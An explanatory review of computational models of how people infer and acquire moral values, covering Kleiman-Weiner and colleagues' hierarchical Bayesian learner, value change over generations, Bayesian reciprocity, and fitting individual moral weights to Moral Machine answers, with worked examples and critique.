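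Five hundred decisions is more than a few, although the paper describes this as learning from sparse observations. The learner saw only 7 decisions from each outsider, barely more than one for each independent weight, and it did badly in those cases. It also knew exactly how much each option would harm or benefit everyone affected, which a child watching adults would rarely know.

The accuracy of the estimates is hard to judge because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show the true and inferred weights as grids of shaded squares and report no measure of error. The inferred weights are also single best guesses, so the grids don't show how sure the learner was of each one.

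The simulation is also a weak test of the hierarchy. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do not report results for a learner without group norms, or for one that estimates how much each person values each other person without using principles. Their two groups had similar values, so a learner that assumed a single norm for the whole society could have used what it knew about its own group to fill in the outsiders' weights and been about right. A better test would use groups with clearly different values.

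The simulation uses no human data, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose the priors because they seemed reasonable and were easy to work with. The results show that a learner of this kind can recover weights from behaviour when the behaviour comes from such weights, but they don't show whether people learn this way.

### What the model leaves out

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues list several simplifications:

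- **One currency.** The model converts every kind of good and harm into a single measure of welfare. People sometimes refuse such exchanges, for example between a life and a sum of money.
- **Known groups.** The learner knows who belongs to which group. Real people belong to many groups, some of them invisible, and may form new groups with others who share their values.
- **No proportionality.** The model has no way to represent the idea that people should get what their work or wrongdoing deserves. If Ana divides a bonus between two colleagues, she values both equally, even if one did three quarters of the work.
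- **One set of weights for all situations.** A parent may put their own child first at home but should treat all the children alike when chaperoning a school trip.

The formula also adds up welfare regardless of how evenly people share it, so it cannot represent guilt about being ahead or resentment about being behind, two of the motives in Stanley and colleagues' dictator games. A learner using this model would have to attribute choices driven by these motives to more or less concern for the other player.

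Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the learner could use evidence besides choices. If a parent says "Family comes first!", the learner could rule out any weighting in which that parent puts kin below another principle. Punishment could also help, because the decision to punish reflects the punisher's own weights.

They also propose a way to include rules that forbid an act whatever its consequences. They subtract a penalty from a person's basic utility:

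$$U^0_i(s,a)=R_i(s)-\delta_i D_i(a)$$

$D_i(a)$ is how seriously act $a$ breaks the rules that person $i$ cares about, and $\delta_i$ is how much weight $i$ gives to those rules. Suppose Ana has to lie to get the 16 for her relative, and the lie carries a penalty of 6. Helping is then worth 0.5 × (−4 − 6) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = −1, and she almost always refuses. If the lie would bring her relative 24 instead, helping is worth +1, and she almost always lies. In this version, a large enough benefit can therefore outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule, much as it can outweigh the bad conscience of Oldenburg and Tan's agents. Modeling a person who would never lie for any benefit requires an unlimited penalty.

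The penalty is part of the basic utility, so Ana also cares about her relative's rules. If her relative objects to lying but Ana does not, and the penalty is the same, the gift is worth 16 − 6 = 10 to the relative. Helping is then worth +0.5 to Ana, and she lies 92% of the time.

The penalty can also depend on intentions, as in the doctrine of double effect, if the learner can infer them from the act. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point to work by Nichols and colleagues on act-based rules for an account of how people learn which acts to penalise. They did not simulate these penalties, so the model they tested contains no prohibitions.

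Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also leave open where the six principles come from, suggesting that they could be innate, the result of some kind of social bargain, or products of evolution, since groups that follow them cooperate better. A later model supports part of the evolutionary explanation. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), simulated agents use Bayesian inference to decide whom to cooperate with, and every interaction can be different. Direct reciprocity emerged when agents met repeatedly, and indirect reciprocity when they met only once but others could watch. These agents also outcompeted simpler fixed-rule strategies.

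### Experiments on people's inferences

Later experiments have tested a simpler version of the inference, in which participants judge how much another person values them. Psychologists call this the welfare trade-off ratio. If someone gives up 12 so that you can have 31, their ratio towards you is at least 12/31, or about 0.39.

*Rational inferences about social valuation* (Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, 2023) reports two studies with a total of 200 participants in the United States. For each of ten partners, participants saw the partner make two choices between money for the partner and money for the participant, then estimated how likely the partner was to give in five other choices.

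For example, a partner might give up \$12 so that you get \$31, and \$2 so that you get \$92. Giving up \$27 so that you get \$30 would take a ratio of at least 0.9. Suppose that before seeing these choices you think any ratio from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that people don't make mistakes. The first choice rules out every ratio below 0.39, and the second adds nothing. The probability that the partner would give up the \$27 rises from 10% to 16%.

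Quillien and colleagues report that participants' predictions matched those of a Bayesian ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible use of the evidence given its assumptions about how people choose. The design separated how much a partner valued the participant from how much money the participant received. All the generous partners delivered the same total, but one gave up \$29 so that the participant could have \$29, while others never made a choice that required much concern for the participant. The selfish partners all cost the participant the same total, but one took \$1 instead of letting the participant have \$35. Participants reported more anger at partners whose choices implied that they gave the participant's welfare less weight relative to their own.

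Participants in this experiment knew that their partners were computer-generated, and imagined that the partners were acquaintances and the money was real. Each partner was either generous both times or selfish both times, so participants never had to interpret mixed evidence.

In Quillien and colleagues' task, as in the 20-agent simulation, the observer knows what the other person gave up. In half the trials of *When giving more makes you look worse* (Horner, Btesh and colleagues, 2026), participants learned how much money someone had shared with them but not whether that person had started with \$20 or \$100. A gift of \$20 could then be everything a poor giver had or a fifth of what a rich giver had. A gift of \$25 could come only from a rich giver who was keeping \$75.

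A Bayesian observer should therefore think less of someone who gives \$25 than of someone who gives \$20. The 129 participants included in the analysis also rated the \$25 givers as caring about them less. When they knew how much the giver had, they always gave higher ratings for larger gifts. The Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with average ratings across the 48 conditions, and it fitted much better than models in which ratings depend only on the size of the gift.

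This is a weaker test of the model's numbers than it sounds, because Horner and colleagues fitted five parameters to the ratings and six more to convert the model's estimates to the seven-point scale. They also switched to a utility function with diminishing returns to money after seeing the data. The drop from \$20 to \$25 is better evidence because it follows from the model's structure, and the simpler models cannot produce it.

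Participants gave the prior less weight than the model did. Before each gift, they saw a raffle machine that determined how much the giver got, with either a 20% or an 80% chance of \$100. Their ratings were consistent with believing that these chances were 41% and 61%. A learner who discounts background information like this would also make less use of what they know about a person's group, which the hierarchical model relies on.

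People may also adjust how much they value others after inferring how much those others value them, according to the doctoral dissertation *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios*. By contrast, in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulation, a reciprocal relationship is either present or absent, and does not strengthen or weaken with how well people treat each other.

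These experiments support one part of the model by showing that people can estimate how much somebody values them from one or two choices, roughly as a Bayesian observer would. Neither Quillien and colleagues nor Horner and colleagues asked participants to infer how much weight someone gives to a principle such as kinship, or what norm a whole group follows. To test both inferences, researchers could show people how a stranger treats a cousin and a colleague, then ask them to predict how the stranger would treat another cousin, and how someone else from the stranger's group would treat their own cousin.

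## How a learner sets its own values

A child who learns that her mother puts family first must still decide whether to do the same. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model this decision with meta-values, which are preferences about which values to hold. One, external alignment, is a wish to share the values of the people the learner cares about. The other, internal alignment, is a wish for principles that fit the learner's feelings about particular people.

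### Copying the people one values

In external alignment, the learner $L$ picks the weights $w_L$ that maximise:

$$U_{\text{external}}(w_L\mid\hat w_L)=-\sum_{i}\alpha_{L,i}(\hat w_L)\sum_{p}\left(w_L^p-w_i^p\right)^2$$

$\hat w_L$ is the learner's current weights, and $w_i^p$ is the learner's best guess at the weight that person $i$ puts on principle $p$. The inner sum measures how far the learner's weights are from that person's. The outer sum makes this gap matter more when $\alpha_{L,i}$, how much the learner currently values person $i$, is higher. The best choice of weights is an average of other people's weights, with each person counted in proportion to how much the learner values them.

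New weights change whom the learner values, which changes the average, so the process repeats until the weights settle. How much the learner values someone therefore determines both whether it helps that person and how much it learns from them.

Suppose Mia's mother, Ana, puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on her group and 0.1 on everyone. Eight unrelated people in their group each put 0.5 on themselves, 0.3 on the group, 0.1 on kin and 0.1 on everyone. Ten outsiders each put 0.5 on themselves, 0.3 on everyone, 0.1 on kin and 0.1 on their own group. Mia starts with no principles and an attachment of 1 to her mother.

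In the first round Ana is the only person Mia values, so Mia copies her weights. But someone with Ana's weights values every group member at 0.2 and every outsider at 0.1. In the second round, Ana counts for 1.5 (the attachment of 1, plus 0.5 from the principles) and the other 18 people together count for 2.6. Ana's share of the average drops from 100% to 37%, and it eventually settles at 26%. The strength of the attachment determines how much of Ana's outlook survives:

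| Mia's attachment to Ana | Ana's share of the average | Kin | Group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave each of their 20 agents one learner to bring up. Learners with an attachment of 10 to their caregiver adopted the caregiver's weights, while those with an attachment of 0.1 ended up near their group's average.

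They then gave the learners a second attachment, to a saint who put high weights on everyone and on the wider cooperative community. Learners with a strong attachment to the saint mostly adopted the saint's weights. In a society with narrow values, a saint who influenced 75% of one generation moved the average further than one who influenced 25%. The change carried over to later generations but did not grow, and they think it might eventually fade. When the saint went on influencing people after death, as through retold stories, values kept shifting. They point out that a demagogue could narrow people's values in the same way.

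An average always lies between the values that go into it, so if nobody in a society cares about outsiders, external alignment alone will never produce anyone who does.

### Fitting principles to feelings

Internal alignment can produce values that nobody held before. The learner picks the weights that maximise:

$$U_{\text{internal}}(w_L\mid\hat w_L)=-\sum_{i}\left[\alpha_{L,i}(\hat w_L)-\sum_{p}w_L^p f^p(L,i)\right]^2$$

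The first term in the brackets is how much the learner actually values person $i$, including any attachment $\phi_{L,i}$ that the principles do not explain. The second is that person's value under the new principles. If the learner has no special attachments, the two terms already match and the learner changes nothing. Otherwise the learner looks for the change in weights that best accounts for the attachments.

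Suppose Mia has settled on weights of 0.15 for kin, 0.20 for her group and 0.15 for everyone, and then falls in love with an outsider, an attachment of 1. Only the principle about everyone covers him. Raising that weight by 1 would account for her love but would make her value the nine other outsiders far more than she feels she does. The best compromise spreads the attachment over all ten outsiders and raises the weight by 0.1. That would also raise the value of her own group's members, though her feelings about them haven't changed, so her weight on the group falls by 0.1. She now values outsiders at 0.25 instead of 0.15, and members of her group still at 0.35.

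Other feelings lead to other adjustments. This table counts only the new feeling, with a strength of 1 for love and −1 for hatred, and leaves out the two reciprocity principles:

| Mia's new feeling | Kin | Group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Loves an outsider | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Loves an unrelated group member | 0.025 | 0.325 | 0.15 |
| Hates an outsider | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
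| Hates an unrelated group member | 0.275 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

The values shifted in the same directions that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report for single learners. Love for a group member moved weight from kin to the group, and love for an outsider moved it towards broader principles. Hatred of an outsider moved an impartial learner towards the group, and hatred of a group member left weight mainly on kin and friends.

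One example is a father with homophobic views who learns that his child is gay. His principles now imply that he should value the child less than he does, and he can resolve the conflict by caring less about the group boundary. This is close to May's explanation for the change in American attitudes towards gay people.

The father could resolve the conflict in other ways, as they acknowledge. He could decide that his child is an exception to the category, or love the child less. The formula allows neither, because it holds the groups and the feelings fixed and adjusts only the principles.

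### Loving a saint and loving a sinner

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues contrast the two mechanisms using a learner who loves a saint and one who loves a sinner. A prejudiced white person who comes to admire Martin Luther King Jr. can copy his impartial values, which is external alignment. Huckleberry Finn feels affection for Jim, who is escaping slavery, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat Jim as not especially virtuous. Huck therefore has no exceptional values to copy and has to change his own principles to accommodate Jim.

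In the simulations, a sinner is an outsider who does not belong to the cooperative community. A learner who loves an outsider within that community can explain the feeling by valuing cooperators everywhere. Only concern for everyone can explain love for a sinner, so loving a sinner broadens a learner's values the most.

The formulas do not separate the two cases this neatly. The suggested reason a learner cannot copy a sinner is that the sinner's values presumably conflict with those of the other people the learner cares about. But external alignment has no exception for sinners, and anyone the learner loves gets a large share of the average. If Mia's beloved outsider puts a weight of 0.9 on himself and 0.1 on everyone, he makes up 17% of her average, and her weight on herself rises from 0.50 to 0.57 in one round. To love the sinner and hate the sin, she would need separate attachments for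 whom she cares about and whom she learns from.

### Change over generations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran these mechanisms over many generations to see how they affect a society. Each new generation watched the previous one, inferred its weights, and set its own weights by both kinds of alignment. The same society of 20 began with high weights on kin and group and very low weights on the two impartial principles (everyone and the cooperative community). In each generation, a fixed share of agents formed a new attachment to someone besides their caregiver.

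In one set of runs, they picked the target of each attachment at random, so that about half fell on outsiders. In the other, agents were more likely to form an attachment to somebody they interacted with often. In the earlier test of inference, only about 13% of the decisions that a learner saw came from outsiders. If attachments follow the same pattern, the share of agents who form a bond across groups in each generation is roughly as follows:

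| Agents forming a new attachment | Target | New bonds across groups, as a share of agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Random | 3% | Very little change |
| 15% | Random | 8% | Complete shift to impartial principles after many generations |
| 25% | Random | 13% | Impartial principles dominate after three generations |
| 5% | By contact | Under 1% | Almost no change |
| 25% | By contact | 3% | Impartial principles overtake after about ten generations |

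The pace mostly follows the number of bonds across groups. The two conditions at 3% ended differently, but 3% of a society of 20 is less than one agent per generation, so the difference could be due to chance.

When the researchers ran the simulations again without internal alignment, values hardly changed, however many attachments agents formed. A learner who loved an outsider still moved towards that outsider's values, but both groups had started with much the same narrow values. The researchers conclude that attachments can change a society's morality only through internal alignment. This almost had to be true within the model, because the other mechanism only averages values.

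### The ratchet

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also started a society with impartial values and let agents form attachments by contact. Most of the new bonds were with kin and group members, but values stayed impartial. From this, the researchers hypothesise a "moral ratchet effect", in which values broaden easily but do not narrow again. They reason that impartial principles already cover the members of one's own group, so loving one of them creates no inconsistency.

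The formula does not support this. An attachment is by definition whatever the principles leave unexplained, so the inconsistency is just as large for an impartial person as for a narrow one. Suppose someone puts 0.5 on herself and 0.5 on everyone, and becomes attached to an unrelated member of her group. The best adjustment adds 0.11 to her weight on the group. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, she values group members at 0.55 and outsiders at 0.45. If she had come to hate one outsider instead, she would value group members at 0.50 and outsiders at 0.40, so the friendship narrows her values about as much as the hatred would.

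The formula does contain a weaker kind of ratchet. Only feelings about outsiders directly change the weight on everyone, so love within the group affects it only through the rescaling. Even so, the weight on the group should rise slowly over the generations, but the simulations found little change. The simulations may handle the weights in a way that the formula does not capture.

Hatred is the larger problem, because the claim about the ratchet covers only positive attachments. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed that hatred can narrow the values of a single impartial learner, but they did not simulate its effects over generations. In the formula, love and hatred of the same strength have equal and opposite effects. If people came to hate outsiders as often as they came to love them, the average weight on everyone would stay the same, and if hatred were more common, it would fall. They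 suggest that being the victim of a crime could have this effect. The ratchet therefore holds at most in a society where bad experiences with outsiders are rarer than good ones.

### Does the model explain moral progress?

One could object that the simulations assume the progress they are supposed to explain. When agents form attachments at random, their feelings already don't depend on group membership, and internal alignment only brings their principles into line with those feelings. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that they set the attachments directly and do not model how people form or break them. They mention empathy, love, contact, stories and argument as possible sources of attachment.

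They reply that attachments are not enough by themselves, as the runs without internal alignment showed. The model also implies that the pattern of attachments affects how fast values change, which researchers could test. For example, a society whose groups rarely meet should change slowly even if its members form many friendships. They describe their particular formulas as provisional and commit only to the general idea that learners align their values with other people's and with their own feelings.

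These replies defend the model as an explanation of how affection for one person could turn into concern for a whole category of people, and why that could happen within a few generations. The model does not fully explain moral progress, because it does not explain why people would come to love outsiders more often than hate them.

In the model, feelings also change principles automatically, but in real life they often don't. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that people may not notice an inconsistency between the two or may be content with it. Some see no inconsistency because they think people they love can still rank lower morally. For example, a husband can adore his wife and think that women should not vote. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people may need to experience the conflict repeatedly before their principles change, which might be why a novel such as *Uncle Tom's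 Cabin* could help.

They also ask when a minority's values would survive and when the majority would absorb them, but did not test it.

### Concern that depends on the other person's

In these simulations, an agent's values never put it at a disadvantage. An agent who cares about everyone would help someone who never helps back, and this has no effect on whether the next generation copies it. Separate research studies which kinds of concern for others can survive among people who might exploit them.

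*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* calls its cooperative agent the Bayesian Reciprocator. This agent cares about other players only as far as it believes that they care in the same way. An early version appears in Kleiman-Weiner's thesis. The agent's utility is:

$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\neq i}B_{ij}\,R_j$$

$R_i$ and $R_j$ are the players' payoffs, and $B_{ij}$ is how strongly player $i$ believes that player $j$ has this same utility function. Mia cares about people because of how they are related to her or because she is attached to them, while the Reciprocator cares about them because of what it thinks they value.

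Suppose Bob is a Reciprocator who can give up 1 so that Alice gains 3. Helping is worth $3B-1$ to him, where $B$ is his probability that Alice is also a Reciprocator, so he helps if $B$ is more than one-third. He starts with $B$ at 50% and splits the rest evenly between two other types, a selfish player and an altruist who values everyone's payoff equally. Suppose also that players do the opposite of what they intend 2.5% of the time.

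If Alice gives on the first turn, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator rises to 66%. If she keeps her money instead, it falls to about 5% and he stops helping. But if she gives first and keeps her money the next time, his belief falls back only to 50%, and he goes on helping because of her earlier gift.

When Alice refuses to help someone, Bob has to work out whether she is selfish or retaliating, and that depends on what she believes about that person. Her beliefs in turn depend on what she thinks the person believes about her, and so on without end. The Reciprocator avoids this regress by assuming that two players' beliefs about each other depend only on events both saw. The shared-norm assumption in the orchard served the same purpose.

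In each generation of the simulations, one player copied another's type, usually that of a player with a high payoff, so that successful types could spread. According to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, external alignment could work similarly if learners formed attachments to successful people.

- **Repeated meetings.** In populations of 10, selfish players did best when pairs met fewer than three times, and Reciprocators were the most common type from three meetings on. With nine meetings, Reciprocators stayed ahead as long as fewer than about 30% of choices came out wrong.
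- **Single meetings with onlookers.** In the version in the thesis, selfish players dominated when the chance of public observation was below one half. Above that, the reciprocal agents could learn whom to cooperate with before meeting them.
- **The repeated prisoner's dilemma.** In this standard test, each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Reciprocators beat the established strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, in nearly all the conditions tested. The older cooperative strategies broke down when errors exceeded 10%, and the Reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate.

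Misperceiving actions does more damage than choosing the wrong action by mistake. In the games with onlookers, selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions. Players assume they all saw the same thing even when they didn't, so a justified refusal can look selfish.

The Reciprocator treats altruists differently from Mia. If Bob sees Alice help Carl, who everyone knows is selfish, he concludes that she is probably an altruist, because a Reciprocator would have refused. His belief that she is like him drops to about 5%, and he stops helping her. This protects the group. In the thesis, players who always defect can return to a population by exploiting unconditional cooperators, and the reciprocal agent prevents this by refusing to cooperate with unconditional cooperators. Of the three types, the altruist comes closest to the impartial values that the ratchet is supposed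 to preserve, but it lost out to selfish players in short relationships and to Reciprocators in longer ones.

The Reciprocator therefore succeeds with a narrow kind of concern. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* calls it "a parochial cooperator", whose concern is limited by shared values instead of kinship or nationality. Who it cares about depends on which types of player it can imagine. The main simulations had only three types, and the Reciprocator knew them all from the start. It forms a belief about whether another player values people exactly as it does, so it cannot recognise someone like Ana, who shares some of its concern but favours her family. A proposed extension would let agents learn the prior, and even the types themselves, through the kind of hierarchical inference Mia would use to learn her group's typical weights.

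## Estimating moral weights from Moral Machine answers

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their model of moral learning only on simulated agents. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) fits a similar hierarchical model to real people's answers. It tests whether eight answers from each person, combined with other people's answers, can predict that person's next five.

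The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, when either choice kills someone. In one dilemma, staying kills three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's passengers, a child and two adults. The dilemmas use twenty kinds of character, including doctors, criminals, pregnant women, dogs and cats, and a typical session has 13 dilemmas. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* that the site had collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

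### From a dilemma to a probability

Kim and colleagues describe each outcome with a list of 24 numbers, which count the survivors of each kind and record circumstances such as how many of them were crossing on red. In the example, if the car swerves and two of the three pedestrians are old men, the entry for "old man" is 2 and the entry for "red light" is 3.

A fixed matrix $A$ of zeros and ones then converts the 24 numbers into 18 more abstract features. All three pedestrians now count under "old". A female doctor counts under both "female" and "doctor", so a choice to save her is also evidence of how the respondent values male doctors. Kim and colleagues call the weights on these features moral principles. Unlike the six principles in Kleiman-Weiner's simulations, they mostly concern what kind of person a victim is rather than how the victim is related to the person choosing.

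If $\Theta_1$ lists the survivors when the car swerves, $\Theta_0$ lists them when it stays, and $w$ is the respondent's weights, the model is:

$$u(\Theta)=w^{\top}A\Theta,\qquad P(\text{swerve})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[u(\Theta_1)-u(\Theta_0)\right]}}$$

This is the Boltzmann choice rule for two options with $\beta$ set to 1. Fixing $\beta$ doesn't restrict the choice probabilities the model can produce, because the weights can be any size and doubling all of them has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. This equivalence also means the model can't distinguish a respondent with strong values from one who answers carefully.

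Suppose a respondent puts a weight of 1 on saving a child, 0.6 on an adult and 0.3 on an elderly person, and adds −0.2 for anyone crossing on red. Swerving is worth 3 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.3, and staying is worth 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. The difference is −1.9, so the respondent swerves 13% of the time. The table compares this respondent with two others, whose weights are also invented.

| Respondent | Elderly person | Crossing on red | Chance of swerving |
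|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 0.3 | −0.2 | 13% |
| Ignores the signal | 0.3 | 0 | 21% |
| Values the elderly more | 0.9 | −0.2 | 48% |

A single answer is weak evidence of which of these people gave it. If the respondent chooses to stay, the odds that they are the first person rather than the second rise by a factor of only 1.1, and the odds that they are the first rather than the third rise by a factor of 1.7.

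### Individuals and their group

Each respondent's weights vary around the average for their group, as in the simulated society of 20 agents, but here the covariance matrix $\Sigma^g$ describes which weights go together as well as how much people differ on each feature. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnant women highly too. If the two weights have a correlation of 0.8, evidence that raises the estimate for infants by one standard deviation raises the estimate for pregnancy by 0.8 standard deviations, even if the respondent has never faced a dilemma with a pregnant woman in it.

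The model learns these correlations from the answers, starting from an LKJ (Lewandowski-Kurowicka-Joe) prior with a parameter of 2. With 18 features, this prior puts most correlations within about 0.2 of zero, so the model infers a strong correlation only if the answers support it. The LKJ distribution covers only correlations, and Kim and colleagues don't say what they assumed about how much people differ on each feature. As an illustration, they fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents, which gave average Danish weights and separate weights for each person.

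### Predicting the last five answers

For the main test, Kim and colleagues picked 10,000 respondents at random from those who had finished a session, and kept each one's first 13 answers. They drew groups of between 4 and 128 people, fitted the models to everyone's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. They compared their model with three simpler ones:

| Model | Weights on | Whose weights |
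|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 24 characters and circumstances | One set for everybody |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract features | One set for everybody |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract features | A separate set for each person, learned from that person alone |
| Full model | 18 abstract features | A separate set for each person, tied together by the group |

Eight two-way answers have only 256 possible combinations, far too few to determine 18 weights. Benchmark 3's accuracy stayed flat as the groups grew, because it doesn't use one person's answers to estimate anyone else's weights. The other three models improved, and the full model kept improving as the number of people rose to 128. The advantage of a group level therefore grew with the size of the group. Kim and colleagues report the accuracies only in a graph, so this test is better evidence for the pattern than for the size of the gain.

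They read the gap between Benchmark 3 and the full model as the gain from the group, and the gap between Benchmark 2 and the full model as the gain from treating people as individuals. But the full model is also the only one that learns which weights go together, which may account for some of each gap. The comparison between Benchmarks 1 and 2 is cleaner because they differ only in the use of abstract features.

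The "groups" in this test were also random samples of the site's users, not countries or cultures. The model therefore learned from the other respondents how Moral Machine users in general tend to answer. That is useful for prediction, but the test doesn't show whether knowing someone's own culture helps.

Kim and colleagues found separate support in response times. They fitted the model to 22,451 answers from 1,727 US respondents and dropped any that took over two minutes. Respondents answered more slowly when the model put the probability of swerving closer to one half. The model was not fitted to response times, so this result is a check on whether it identifies the hard dilemmas. Kim's master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles* (2018), proposed response times as a further source of evidence about a person's values.

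A hierarchical model assumes a form for people's values, and that assumption can be wrong. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) compared a hierarchical Bayesian model with deep neural networks on simulated Moral Machine participants, and the networks did better when the participants didn't fit the Bayesian model's assumptions. With enough data, though, an interpretable model can also be accurate. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) developed an interpretable choice model that matched a neural network on a large set of Moral Machine decisions.

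### When the group stops mattering

Kim and colleagues always trained on eight answers per person, so their test can't show how many answers a person must give before the group becomes unimportant. A simplified calculation gives an idea. The model's estimate of one weight is roughly an average of the group's typical value and the value that the person's own answers suggest. Dilemmas that the person finds nearly even are the most informative, and $n$ of them, if the options differ by one on the feature in question, narrow its weight to within about $2/\sqrt{n}$. If group members typically differ by $\tau$, the person's own answers supply a share of $n\tau^2/(n\tau^2+4)$ of the estimate:

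| Answers that bear on the weight | Own share if members differ by 0.5 | Own share if members differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 33% |
| 8 | 33% | 67% |
| 30 | 65% | 88% |
| 100 | 86% | 96% |

Eight answers spread over 18 features leave only a few for each, so the top rows apply to a Moral Machine session. In those rows the estimate comes mostly from the group, whose influence would become minor only after dozens of answers on each feature. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the learner already knows the other 17 weights.

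A test with more answers per person gave results consistent with this. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) collected 30 training answers to Moral Machine dilemmas from each participant. Small neural networks that each learned from one person reached 79% accuracy, and a network that learned from everyone reached 77%, a difference well within the margin of error. With a different network design, the individual models reached 67% and the shared one 77%. So at 30 answers per person, individual data was roughly enough to replace the group's, provided the individual models were simple enough. The comparison did not include a hierarchical model, which uses both individual and group data.

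Researchers with more data per person or country have dropped the group level. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses only Moral Machine users who gave between 100 and 500 answers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each of 137 countries as a single voter. It cites Kim and colleagues for this representation but fits each country's 24 weights separately, and leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* also has no group level, though it has only 13 answers per respondent. It counts how often each of 51,122 respondents followed or disregarded particular ethical principles, so nothing reduces the noise from a single session in each profile.

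### What an answer reveals about a person's values

Drivers hardly ever choose between two groups of victims whose ages and professions they know. Moral Machine respondents are told who will certainly die, and they give up nothing themselves. When Ana gives up 4 so that her relative gains 16, we can infer how much she values the relative against herself, but from a Moral Machine answer we can infer only how the respondent ranks strangers.

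Kim and colleagues note that features such as age are not specific to cars. They suggest testing whether weights learned from one kind of dilemma predict answers to another, but did not run that test. Other researchers want to replace the dilemmas. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, one group has piloted believable traffic situations and plans to present them to thousands of people.

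People also don't always give the same answer twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, participants in the larger study (82 people) stuck to their choice at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they did so about 86% of the time. Participants also took longer to answer these pairs and were less consistent when they found the choice difficult, which matches what Kim and colleagues found about response times.

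The choice rule can absorb some of this inconsistency because it already treats every answer as partly random. A person who picks the same patient 86% of the time behaves as if the two patients differed in utility by 1.8. But 86% is then close to the best accuracy that any model could reach on such pairs. Boerstler and colleagues also found that models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, so participants may have changed how they decided rather than only making occasional mistakes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found several mechanisms of change, and some people considered fewer factors over time. Kim and colleagues trained and tested on a single session, so we can't tell from their accuracy whether the same weights would hold a week later.

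A model could predict every answer without showing that the answers are right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that anyone who builds a "moral machine" would presumably want to know whether it is moral, and that the utilities people reveal are at best rough indicators of that. It adds that Kim and colleagues were careful not to claim more. They set out to describe how people decide, although they also call the work a step towards a car with human moral values.

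They do say that an AI agent should recognise when someone's choice comes from "socially inappropriate moral values" or from a mistake. To detect mistakes, they suggest looking at response times, since a person who takes a long time over an ultimately wrong decision was probably unsure. But the model has no standard for calling a decision wrong. It can identify an answer that is unusual for the person or the group, but a whole group can be consistently and quickly wrong.

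Combining many people's weights doesn't supply the missing standard either. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) learned a model for each of 1.3 million Moral Machine users, from about 14 answers each, and summarised them in a single model that picks a winner as a vote would. Kim and colleagues see this as a natural complement to their own work. The summary model scored 98.2% when there were two options, but this measures how closely it matches the individual models, and nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted.

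*Computational ethics* proposes a computational version of reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy that adjusts judgments and general principles until they fit together. Fitted weights would be one input, and a principle could be a reason to overrule them. This answers the objection to treating popular answers as correct, but it needs a source of principles, which the Moral Machine model doesn't provide.

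### Small samples and moral contexts

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also uses only a few judgments per person. It fitted a small neural network to 20 of each person's choices about who should receive a kidney, and the network predicted their other choices with 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also express indecision. Language models barely improved when shown the same 20 examples, so they failed to use information that the neural network had learned from.

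Over and Greenberg (2025), in *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*, had Americans rate moral scenarios and fitted a small regression on 15 moral dimensions to each person's ratings. Their work has not been peer reviewed. For most people, about eight of the 15 dimensions were enough to predict ratings of new scenarios, but the set differed from person to person. Kim and colleagues' prior fits this pattern poorly, because a normal distribution gives each person at least some weight on every feature.

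All of these models give a person one set of weights. But people may judge the same act differently depending on the situation. For example, they may judge killing an attacker differently from killing a bystander. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) built COMETH, a system to learn such distinctions. They wrote 300 scenarios about six kinds of act, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. The 101 participants judged whether the act in each scenario they saw deserved blame, support or neither.

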